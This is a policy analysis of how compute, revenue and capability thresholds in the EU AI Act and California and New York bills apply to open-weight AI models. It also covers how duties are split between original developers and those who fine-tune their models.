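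| Open-weight model | Year | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (US states)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Nemotron-4 340B | 2024 | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Meta Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 72B | 2024 | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | No |
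| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 32 billion | about 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | – | Passes 10^25 at 34 trillion tokens | Uncertain | Almost certainly not |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 104 billion | – | Passes 10^25 at 16 trillion tokens | Probably | Almost certainly not |
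| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 2026 | 23 billion | – | Passes 10^25 at 72 trillion tokens | Probably not | Almost certainly not |

Probably none of these models reached 10^26. In 2026 Rahman still described Llama 3.1 405B, by then almost two years old, as the largest published open model by training compute. Kimi K3 would have needed to train on about 61 trillion tokens to overtake it. The American threshold that open-source developers have fought since 2024 therefore probably doesn't yet cover any open-weight release. That supports Wiener's assurances about SB 1047, but it also means the state laws, as written, do almost nothing about open-weight models.

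The EU's threshold covers a few open-weight releases, though not obviously the right ones. Llama 3.1 405B is above it, while K2-Horizon, a far stronger model, is probably below it. *K2-Horizon* reports that the model outscored GPT-5.6 Terra, a closed OpenAI model from 2026, on a test of using software tools, though it does worse on advanced science.

Closed models crossed both thresholds earlier. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out that another 22 had reached that level. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch labelled the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. OpenAI's GPT-5 was below 10^26, at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP according to an Epoch estimate that Rahman cites.

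Forecasters expected these numbers to rise quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. If Epoch AI's projection is roughly right, today's American threshold will eventually cover many open-weight models, including some well behind the best of their time, and developers who are exempt now may lose their exemption.

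### Adding money or capability to the test

No current or proposed rule relies on compute alone to decide every duty. The table compares the main designs.

| Rule | Compute | Second test | Effect of the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Case-by-case assessment | Can add a model below the threshold or release one above it |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Exempts cheaper models completely |
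| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Adds heavier duties |
| Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 | 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Exempts smaller companies completely |
| US Executive Order 14409 | None | Cyber capability in classified tests | Decides coverage alone |

Passing the EU's threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A provider whose model passes 10^25 has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, but may argue that the model exceptionally does not pose systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its benchmark results and number of users. But evidence about users exists only after release, so a designation that relies on it comes too late for anyone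 to test an open-weight model before publication. The Commission's discretion also leaves developers below 10^25 less certain whether their models will be designated than a fixed threshold would.

California's law has no such procedure for individual models. A developer at 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties, while one at 1.1 × 10^26 has at least the basic ones, whatever their models can do. This rule is crude but easy to plan around. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a comment from the Institute for Law & AI (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), defends some arbitrariness by comparing thresholds to speed limits, since nothing special happens between 65 and 66 miles per hour either. It adds that developers usually differ in compute by orders of magnitude, so most will know which side of the threshold they are on.

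Revenue is a good guide to which developers can afford to comply, but it doesn't reliably show how dangerous their models are. It also separates open-weight developers for reasons that have little to do with their models. A start-up that gives its weights away earns nothing from most of the people who use them, so it could publish a very capable model and stay below the $500 million threshold. Meta's advertising revenue puts it above the threshold, because California counts the revenue of the whole company and its affiliates.

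In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal testing mandate with a compute threshold ten times lower than the states'. Its revenue test counts only revenue from AI, so on its own it would exempt a rich company that gives its models away. But such a company would usually meet the alternative test of $1 billion a year in AI research and development. Developers that meet neither test would have none of the proposed duties, whereas California requires at least a basic report from smaller developers once they pass 10^26 operations.

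Anthropic sells access to closed models, so open-source developers have reason to be suspicious of rules it recommends, but this one would spare many of them. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers of leading open-weight models, spent $141 million and $216 million on computing for research and development over recent one-year periods, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Salaries and other costs would add to that, but both companies were far below $1 billion. The proposal could therefore leave out the developers of some of the strongest open-weight models, which is a weakness for anyone worried about such models.

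A capability threshold avoids these problems by directly testing whether a model can do something dangerous. Arnold and Bernardo consider capability a better proxy for risk than compute and more likely to stay accurate, but harder to define and measure. The June executive order uses a capability threshold for cyberattacks. Such a test requires a finished model. It also gives developers a reason to test badly, because a model that doesn't show its abilities stays exempt from the law. Anthropic kept compute for now but suggested that a capability threshold might make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

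### The trouble with counting dollars

SB 1047's $100 million cost test used average cloud prices at the start of training. The R Street coalition complained that a competitor could escape the law by training an equivalent model six months later. A worked example shows how far this complaint is correct.

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69.4 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, so SB 1047 would have covered the model. If the rental price falls below about $1.44 an hour, the same run costs less than $100 million, and the bill would not have covered the model even though training it took the same amount of computing.

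The price has to fall by 28 percent, to $1.44 an hour, before this happens, so most competitors six months apart would have received the same treatment. But that price is not far-fetched, since Denain and Wu use prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour to estimate recent training costs.

They also assume that developers use less of each chip's capacity. The example implies about 40 percent for a chip like Nvidia's H100, which can theoretically perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, while Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent. Within their ranges, a run of 10^26 operations would cost between $120 million and $562 million, so SB 1047 would have covered it in every case. However, chips work faster on less precise numbers. With the peak speed of 1.513 × 10^15 that Denain and Wu use for one model trained that way, the lowest cost falls to $79 million, and SB 1047 would not have covered the run. Two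 developers could therefore have done equally large training runs in the same month, and the bill might have covered only the one that used more precise numbers.

So the coalition was right that a cost rule treats equivalent models differently. Whether that is a fault depends on the law's purpose. A $100 million threshold equals 10^26 operations when computing costs $1.44 an hour and twice that at 72 cents, so it exempts larger training runs as prices fall. That makes sense if the aim is to regulate only the few richest developers, but little sense if the aim is to prevent a particular harm, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if it was cheap to train.

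California's legislators left the cost test out of SB 53, so two runs of 10^26 now count equally whatever they cost. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because equivalent models don't need equal amounts of compute. *Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot's new methods improved "overall scaling efficiency" by about 2.5 times over K2, meaning that the same compute yields a better model. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 run with 4 × 10^25, for about $56 million in the example above. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 would cover the developer that used 10^26 and exempt the one that used 4 × 10^25.

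A drafter who still wants a cost test must also say which costs count. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training run, which produces the released model, accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, 12.3 percent of Z.ai's and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Counting only the final run favours developers who experiment a lot before training a modest model, while counting everything, as Anthropic's research-spending test does, favours those who learn from other companies' experiments, which open publication makes easier.

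### Where compute and capability diverge

Epoch AI estimates the compute behind secretive developers' models from their benchmark scores, and the error in those estimates indicates how loosely compute and performance are connected. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, leaving each one out in turn, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

The errors went in both directions. DeepSeek-V2 performed as well as the method would predict for a model with 4.6 times its compute. Qwen2.5 72B, with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, performed like a model with 1.5 × 10^25, so it was below the EU's threshold by compute but above it by performance. Llama 3.1 405B performed like a model with about two-thirds of its compute. A 2.2-fold error is small compared with the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds, but it is large enough to put many models near either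 threshold on the wrong side of it.

These errors grow as training methods improve. K3 came out a year after K2, so if Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain were typical of a year's progress, developers would need only about 10^25 FLOP after two and a half years to match a model that takes 10^26 today. A threshold fixed at 10^26 would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. One company's figure for one year is weak evidence of a trend, and Moonshot's architecture may be an unusually large improvement. Still, people drafting a threshold should not expect it to correspond to the same level of capability three years later.

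Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that another company used. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic has reported that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models. Even if each exchange contained 5,000 tokens, that would be about 65 billion tokens, or 0.4 percent of what Moonshot used to train K2. Training on them would add little to a model's compute total, which would also exclude the far larger amount of compute that Anthropic used to train Claude. It is uncertain how much such data helps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) attributes at least some of the recent Chinese progress to distillation but also points out that catching up is easier than going first.

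New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. That would catch a large, deliberate effort, but a developer could do a lot of training on a few billion tokens for less than $5 million, and a regulator would have to prove where the tokens came from.

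A training-compute threshold doesn't count the compute a model uses while answering. Many recent models reason at length before they reply, and do better on hard problems when they can reason for longer. The company behind a closed model decides how much of this to allow, but anyone who can pay for the chips can let an open-weight model run for as long as they like. Arnold and Bernardo argue that training compute is still informative, because when two models get equal time to reason, the one trained with more compute tends to do better. That is a fair reason to rank models by training compute, but it doesn't help a regulator decide how capable a particular model is, since that depends on how much compute the user lets it use.

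Distributed training, in which a developer links small groups of chips over the internet, mainly makes compute harder to verify. Rahman modelled a developer trying to stay hidden by using only groups equivalent to 16 or fewer Nvidia H100 chips, connected at home internet speeds. Passing 10^25 FLOP this way would require about $31 million of hardware, and passing 10^26 about $3.8 billion. This difficulty matters less for open-weight releases than for secret models, because publishing the weights reveals that the model exists and how many parameters it has.

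Rahman's results also contain an example of the opposite error. Training over slow connections wastes a lot of computation, so scattered chips would have to perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations to do the equivalent of 10^25 in a single data centre. The resulting model would be only as good as one that a data centre could train efficiently with 6.4 × 10^24. Universities or volunteers who openly pooled their chips this way could therefore face duties under the EU's threshold for a model that would have been exempt if a company had trained it in one building.

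Other models above 10^25 also look like poor candidates for tests of catastrophic risk. Epoch AI lists a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, at 1.1 × 10^25, and video generators from OpenAI and Google, which it thinks probably passed the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B has been public since 2024, and much smaller models have overtaken it.

Kimi K3 is the most important example of a capable open-weight model that a threshold misses. In July 2026, codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* cited an independent index on which K3 scored 57.1, against 59.9 for the leader, Claude Fable 5. scaling01 used a different index, which gives more weight to difficult tests, and put K3 four to five months behind the best American models. By either measure K3 was a frontier model in the ordinary sense, but it almost certainly didn't meet the American legal definition.

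The benchmarks Moonshot published for K3 don't show whether the state laws missed a dangerous model. scaling01 noticed that none of the 35 tested cyberattacks, biology, chemistry or anything else related to safety. A model that is very good at building websites may still be of little use to someone making a pathogen. K3's general benchmark results do show that it deserved a closer look, which a 10^26 threshold doesn't require.

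### Keeping compute as a first filter

Despite all this, compute is the best place to start. No regulator could test every model on Hugging Face to find the few that need testing. Developers can use compute to work out whether the law applies to them, without revealing the model or waiting for an official's opinion, and compute is hard to fake on a large scale. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, makes this case in detail and concludes that a threshold should be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with some way of updating it.

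A compute threshold can withstand the objection that compute doesn't measure danger, provided that crossing it has modest consequences. Wrongly including a harmless model is a minor mistake if the developer only has to run a short set of capability tests, but a serious one if the developer faces audits, liability and a possible ban on release. In the second case, developers will understandably fight over the number. Arnold and Bernardo therefore recommend using compute to select the models to examine, and the test results to decide which of them face heavier duties. They also suggest lighter requirements for some developers, and exemptions for models that have been in use for months without adding to a risk. Such an exemption could end an open-weight developer's reporting duties, but it can't replace a test before release.

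A filter of this kind can be set lower than 10^26, which currently catches no open-weight models. A threshold of 10^25 would probably include K3, and a developer that can pay for such a run can also pay for a few days of testing. Lowering it to 10^24 would add DeepSeek-V3, both earlier Kimi models and Qwen2.5 72B, but it would also start to include models from non-profits. Ai2's OLMo 2 32B, trained on about 6 trillion tokens, works out to 1.2 × 10^24. Rahman describes a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues that would go further than testing, with an international agreement to ban training above 10^24 altogether. For a testing mandate, 10^25 seems the better choice because it covers the largest open releases without yet affecting developers who publish for research.

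Small specialised models need a threshold of their own. President Biden's 2023 executive order set one for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general figure. This reasonably addresses the worry about small models that Newsom later raised, because it lowered the threshold only where a particular danger justified it. It would not catch a general-purpose model that was trained with little computing power but had unexpected abilities.

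K2-Horizon might be such a model, and any general compute threshold that exempted Ai2 might miss it. A second trigger could help by requiring a developer below 10^25 FLOP to run the same short tests if its model scored as well on named public benchmarks as the models the law already covers. Most developers run those benchmarks before release anyway, so they would know in time whether they had to run the tests. The rule would give developers a reason to hide good scores, but few who want people to download their model would do that.

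## Dividing duties between the original developer and those who modify the model

A compute threshold identifies a model, but a published model soon exists in many versions. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, estimate that thousands of people and organisations, from individuals to multinationals, modify other developers' models. A mandate has to define when someone who modifies a model takes on duties of their own, and which duties the original developer still has for versions it did not make.

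SB 1047, the European Commission's guidelines and SB 53 all use compute to decide when a modifier becomes responsible, but each measures it differently.

### SB 1047: a fixed amount

An early draft of SB 1047 counted a model as a derivative unless someone had trained it entirely independently, so the original developer would have stayed responsible for its model however much another company retrained it. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticized the bill for having no reasonable way to tell a derivative from a new model. Legislators then tried treating a modified model as new if the modifier used more than 25 percent of the original's compute. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought this sensible, since below that share the original developer had done most of the work.

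The final bill used a fixed amount of compute instead. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, became its developer. Only a person's own fine-tuning counted because, as Calvin explained, a published model may already have been fine-tuned by an unknown amount. At the $2 per chip-hour used in the earlier example, 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $42 million, so the $10 million floor would have exempted nobody who reached the compute threshold. It would have mattered only if chips became much cheaper or the state lowered that threshold.

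The bill handled cheaper fine-tunes badly. In July 2024, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), its definition of a derivative included every copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. In August, the $10 million floor was added to this definition as well. The text the California Legislature passed covered copies fine-tuned with computing power "not exceeding three times 10^25" operations whose cost "exceeds ten million dollars". At the example's prices, this covered only fine-tunes between 7.2 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

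Other clauses would still have counted some cheaply modified copies as derivatives, with results that probably no one intended. A copy was a derivative if someone had modified it without fine-tuning, or had "combined" it "with other software". So someone who disabled a model's refusals by editing the weights directly would have created a derivative, but someone who trained the refusals away for $100 would not have, unless they also built the model into an app.

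Commentators disagreed about what the clause meant. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, and Brooks both read it as making the original developer responsible for every fine-tune costing less than $10 million. The legal blog Inside Global Tech wrote that the clause covered fine-tunes of at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have made the same copy both a derivative and a new covered model. Drafters can avoid the problem by defining a derivative as any modified copy that does not have a new developer.

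### The European guidelines: a third of the original

The EU's AI Act doesn't say when a modifier becomes responsible, so the European Commission (2025) addressed this in guidelines that July. In principle, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model".

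Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a modifier reaches the threshold by training on a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 5.2 trillion tokens. The Commission chose a proportion because training on the same amount of data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed amount of compute would treat modifiers of large and small models differently.

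The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute, but Moonshot's did when it made K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on about as many tokens as it had used the first time. The guidelines treat a provider's later training of its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another company doing the same training would have become a provider about a third of the way through.

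If the original model does not pose systemic risk, the new provider only has to document the modification and the data used for it, and have a copyright policy for that data. If it does, the new provider must notify the Commission and take on all the duties for systemic-risk models, including evaluation.

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. This treats the original as only just large enough for its category, which can be very wrong for models below the systemic-risk threshold. If a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a modifier who knows that may use up to 3 × 10^24, while one who cannot find out or estimate the figure may use only about a ninetieth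 as much.

### SB 53: the modifier's own compute

SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA legal database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the computing power used in both the original training run and any later fine-tuning when determining whether a model is a frontier model. But someone is a frontier developer only if "the person has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires. On the natural reading, someone who fine-tunes another company's frontier model therefore has a frontier model but is not a frontier developer, and only frontier developers have duties. The attorney general could argue that the original computing power counts because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the definition of a frontier model, but the words "the person has used" suggest otherwise.

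The original developer has no specific duties for versions that other people make. But its framework must address foreseeable catastrophic risks from deploying the model, and it is easy to foresee that someone will remove the refusals from a published model.

### One start-up under three rules

Suppose a start-up takes an open-weight model like Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and fine-tunes it with 10^23 FLOP. This is a large fine-tune, which would use about 41 billion tokens and cost $139,000 at the example's prices.

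The start-up would have no duties under any of the three rules. SB 1047 would not have covered the original model, which is below 10^26. In the EU, the start-up would have to use 127 times as much compute as it did to pass a third of the original's training compute. Under SB 53, the original training and the fine-tuning together are still well below 10^26. The original developer would have to evaluate the model and manage its risks in the EU, but would have no duties under SB 1047 or SB 53.

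Changing the numbers produces different answers.

| Original model (FLOP) | Start-up's fine-tuning (FLOP) | Responsible under SB 1047 (vetoed)? | Responsible under the EU guidelines? | Responsible under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^23 | No | No | No |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | No | Yes, with systemic-risk duties | No |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 | Probably not | Yes, with systemic-risk duties | Probably not, though the result is a frontier model |
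| 3 × 10^26 | 10^23 | No | No | No, though the result is a frontier model |
| 3 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No, though the result is a frontier model |
| Unknown, without systemic risk | 10^23 | No | Yes, with limited duties | No |

If the original model was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the EU's one-third threshold is 10^26 FLOP. The EU would therefore not treat a start-up that used 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the model as a provider, though SB 1047 would have. The European rule is fairer to people who modify small models, but it also allows the most extra training before provider duties apply on the largest models, where a modification could matter most.

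If the start-up adds 7 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25, the total is 1.08 × 10^26. The result is a frontier model under California's SB 53, but neither company is a frontier developer, because each stayed below the threshold. A single company that did all the training would be covered. SB 53 combines the revenue of affiliated companies but not their compute, so a developer might avoid the law by having a subsidiary do the second stage of training. The EU guidelines count training "on behalf of the provider" as the provider's own. The California Department of Technology has to recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update SB 53's definitions, and could propose counting the original compute whenever a modifier has added a large share.

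### What the original developer can reasonably owe

Williams and colleagues doubt that original developers can predict or prevent every risky modification. They list seven kinds of duty that a regulator could place on these developers, and note that many would be impractical for open models. An open-weight developer can still test what modifications might do, leave a safety margin for them, set licence terms and pass on information.

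The argument for placing duties on the original developer is that only the developer can test the model, or let someone else test it, before everyone can download it. The people who modify it also vary in skill and intentions, and those who intend harm won't report their test results.

Nobody can list all the changes that thousands of strangers will make to a model, but some, such as removing refusals, are close to certain. A law can require tests for those without making the developer liable for every change nobody foresaw. The Commission reasons similarly when it says that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how modifications above the one-third threshold will change systemic risk, which implies that smaller ones remain partly the original provider's concern.

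Legislators also have to decide whether developers may pass on their responsibility by contract. Section 22606 of SB 1047 ruled this out (LegiPlex, *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions*, 2024). The EU guidelines allow something similar. If a developer first supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use there, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market becomes the model's provider, even if it changed nothing. For a start-up, this could be a much heavier burden than the one-third rule, since it would be responsible for training it had no part in. When a developer uploads a model to a site such as Hugging Face, the guidelines treat the developer as the provider, rather than the site.

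Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and duties on original developers that account for later modifications. They would place duties on modifiers only if these measures prove insufficient, partly because they found verified cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce". They suggest that such harm may be hard to trace to a modification, and their paper dates from March 2025, when open-weight models were much weaker. Still, the scarcity of verified cases is a good reason to begin with the original developer, and each model has only one.

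### What model cards need to tell modifiers

Modifiers can only meet their duties if they know what they are modifying. They usually learn this from the model card, which is published with the weights and describes the model's uses, training and limits. SB 53 lets developers include their required transparency report in the model card.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a card, 75.2 percent of them had safety-specific fields, and 21.2 percent had a policy on acceptable use. The safety figure probably overstates the quality of safety documentation, because the researchers searched for keywords, and a card can mention a risk without reporting a test. Many cards warned only that the model might produce harmful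 content, without saying what the developer had tested or when the safeguards failed. More popular models were no better documented.

Cards also tend to omit which other models contributed to training, for example by generating data. Chae and colleagues call this "hidden heritage". It prevents a modifier from knowing where a model's refusals came from or what else the model may have learned. Their proposed safety card prioritizes this history and makes benchmark results optional, but for a testing mandate the results matter more. A start-up deciding whether to repeat a test needs to know what the original developer tested, on which version, and after what modifications. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers also recommend tests for modified versions and say which changes would take a model outside the limits they consider safe.

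The card should also state training compute, because the one-third rule depends on it. SB 53 doesn't require this figure in the transparency report, and the EU doesn't require developers to publish it for free and open-source models without systemic risk, which are exempt from most documentation duties. Developers of these models must still publish the weights and information on architecture and use, but without a token count, a start-up may be unable to estimate the compute and would then have to use the very strict fallback. Adding the compute figure to the card would prevent this and take the developer almost no work.

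A model card gives modifiers information without placing obligations on them. Chae and colleagues argue that common open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, grant such broad rights that a separate acceptable-use policy is often unenforceable. They propose a modified Apache licence with the restrictions built in. Developers who follow the Open Source Initiative's definition could not accept such a licence, because the definition forbids discriminating between fields of use. The Commission is more flexible and still treats a licence with proportionate safety restrictions as free and open-source.

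### When a small change matters more than a large one

The weakness of all three rules is that compute measures how much someone trained a model, not what they trained it to do. Training on about 200,000 tokens can begin to change a model's behaviour. For Llama 3.1 405B, that takes about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, which costs less than a dollar in chip time at the example's prices. The Commission's one-third threshold for the same model is about 26 million times higher. Conversely, a company could become a provider by training a model on trillions of tokens of Icelandic, without making the model any more dangerous.

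Small changes can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite 2023 research by Davidson and others, which found that most techniques for improving models after training raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. A fivefold gain would make a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP perform like one trained with 1.9 × 10^26, above California's threshold, with less than 4 × 10^23 FLOP of fine-tuning. These gains were on particular tasks. Developers now apply many such techniques before release, so modifiers probably have less left to gain.

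Some modifications use hardly any training compute, such as connecting a model to tools, running it inside a program that plans its work, or merging the weights of two versions. Successive modifiers can also each stay below the one-third threshold but exceed it together. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that fine-tuning removes safeguards inside a model but that outside controls can survive it. For example, a cloud company that runs modified models for its customers can still filter requests, so a regulator could give it duties that make no sense for someone who only publishes weights.

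The Commission could respond to a small but dangerous fine-tune, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's capabilities or risk. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically above a third, and start-ups will reasonably rely on that.

Williams and colleagues sketch a rule that depends more on what the modifier did. It would apply only to modified versions of models that the law already covers. Modifiers would have duties if they had knowingly and significantly altered the safeguards, or had other reasons to think the risk might now be unacceptable. Such reasons include a warning from the original developer, much better performance at tasks in a high-risk field, and heavy use of compute, perhaps a tenth of the threshold for covered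 models. These modifiers would register with the authorities and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had reduced it.

Under this rule, the start-up that used 10^23 FLOP would have no duties if it trained the model on medical records, but would have to register if it deliberately removed the model's refusals. That distinction makes more sense than any compute threshold. However, modifiers would have to judge their own work, and many hobbyists who publish versions without refusals could not carry out a serious risk assessment.

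An exemption that Williams and colleagues mention in a footnote would solve most of this problem. Modifiers who removed safeguards could be exempt if the original developer had shown that the model posed no unacceptable risk without them. A regulator could require developers of open-weight models to show this as part of the test before release. Hobbyists would then not have to register to alter the refusals of a model that had passed. The regulator could limit duties to modifiers who add a great deal of training or train a model in a dangerous field such as virology, since the original developer's test is least informative about models changed in these ways.

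## Deciding whether open-weight models face the same tests, different tests or none

American officials, companies and researchers spent much of 2026 arguing over whether open-weight developers should have to test their models at all. Most discussed open models as a single category to ban, exempt or treat like any other model. Considering the usual duties one at a time is easier, because open weights make some of them impossible to meet and do not affect others.

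### The duties an open-weight developer can meet

The table lists seven duties common in frontier AI laws and bills. It has a separate column for open-weight developers' own services, because many of these developers also offer their models that way and control the service as fully as a closed developer does.

| Duty | Before release | After release, on the developer's own service | After release, for downloaded copies |
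|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Yes | Too late | Too late |
| Publishing a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it can promise little |
| Reporting serious incidents | Yes | Yes | Only those the developer hears about |
| Keeping the weights secure | Yes | No, the weights are public | Never |
| Monitoring use | Yes, by staff and outside testers | Yes | Never |
| Shutting the model down | Yes | Yes | Never |
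| Restricting a deployed model | Does not arise | Yes | Never |

Before publication, an open-weight model is on the developer's machines, just as a closed one is, and staff can test it, guard it and switch it off. After publication, the developer cannot carry out the last four duties for any copy that someone else has downloaded. A drafter can limit those duties to what the developer controls, as Wiener eventually did with SB 1047's shutdown clause, without giving up anything a regulator could have enforced.

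Incident-reporting rules need more careful wording. SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident if it leads to death or injury. Once the weights are public, nobody needs authorisation to access them. Catastrophic misuse would still count as an incident, but the developer might first learn of it from news reports. AB 1, a California bill of December 2026, would require reports within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). An open-weight developer can meet such deadlines only if they run from when it learns of an incident rather than from when the incident happens.

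Every developer can meet a duty to test its model before release, whether or not it plans to publish the weights. A developer's lack of control over the model after release is therefore not enough to justify an exemption from testing.

### The American exemption

On August 4, White House staff briefed invited companies on the voluntary review framework that President Trump's June executive order had called for, but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models and includes a statement that nothing in it restricts them after release.

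Reports differ on which open-weight models are excluded. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described an exemption for American companies' models, while Axios mentioned no such limit. The exclusion may also be temporary, since Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials at the August 4 meeting said they were considering adding open-weight models.

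Outsiders cannot easily find out whether they have done so. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) wrote in September that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished that month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026), and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. An open-weight developer planning an expensive training run can't rely on an exemption that officials could withdraw without telling the developer.

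Open-weight models can go through the review before release, though one possible defence of the exemption is that the review suits only closed models. During the review, the developer limits its own employees' access to the model, keeps it in a high-security environment and logs everyone who uses it. These precautions make most sense for a company that will go on guarding its weights, but a developer can take them just as well with a model it has not yet published. They matter for that model too, because someone who steals it during the review gets it before defenders have had any chance to prepare.

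The secrecy is a stronger reason for concern. If officials object to a closed model, its developer can often satisfy them by adding filters or restricting who may use it. An open-weight developer may only be able to choose whether to publish. The criteria are also so vague that officials could object to almost anything. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmarks but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Open-source developers are right to fear such a review, but they would have much less to fear from a published test with a stated pass mark and a right of appeal.

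### What the July letter defended

The best-known recent defence of open weights is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter of July 24, 2026 with more than 250 signatories. They include Hugging Face, Mozilla and EleutherAI, which had jointly criticised SB 1047, as well as OpenAI and Google, whose most capable models are closed. At the time, officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, partly in response to alleged distillation of American models.

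The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control weights once they are released and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They oppose prohibiting open weights in response, and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or push innovation overseas. They also say that openness lets more people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

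The signatories do not ask for an exemption from testing, and they count "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" among the benefits of openness. However, they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If a harm is demonstrated only once someone has suffered it, no test before release could be justified. But a laboratory result might also count as demonstration, in which case the signatories are asking for a testing mandate. A regulator consulting them should ask which they meant, though their answers would probably differ.

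Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied within days. Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei said it had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. But he disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

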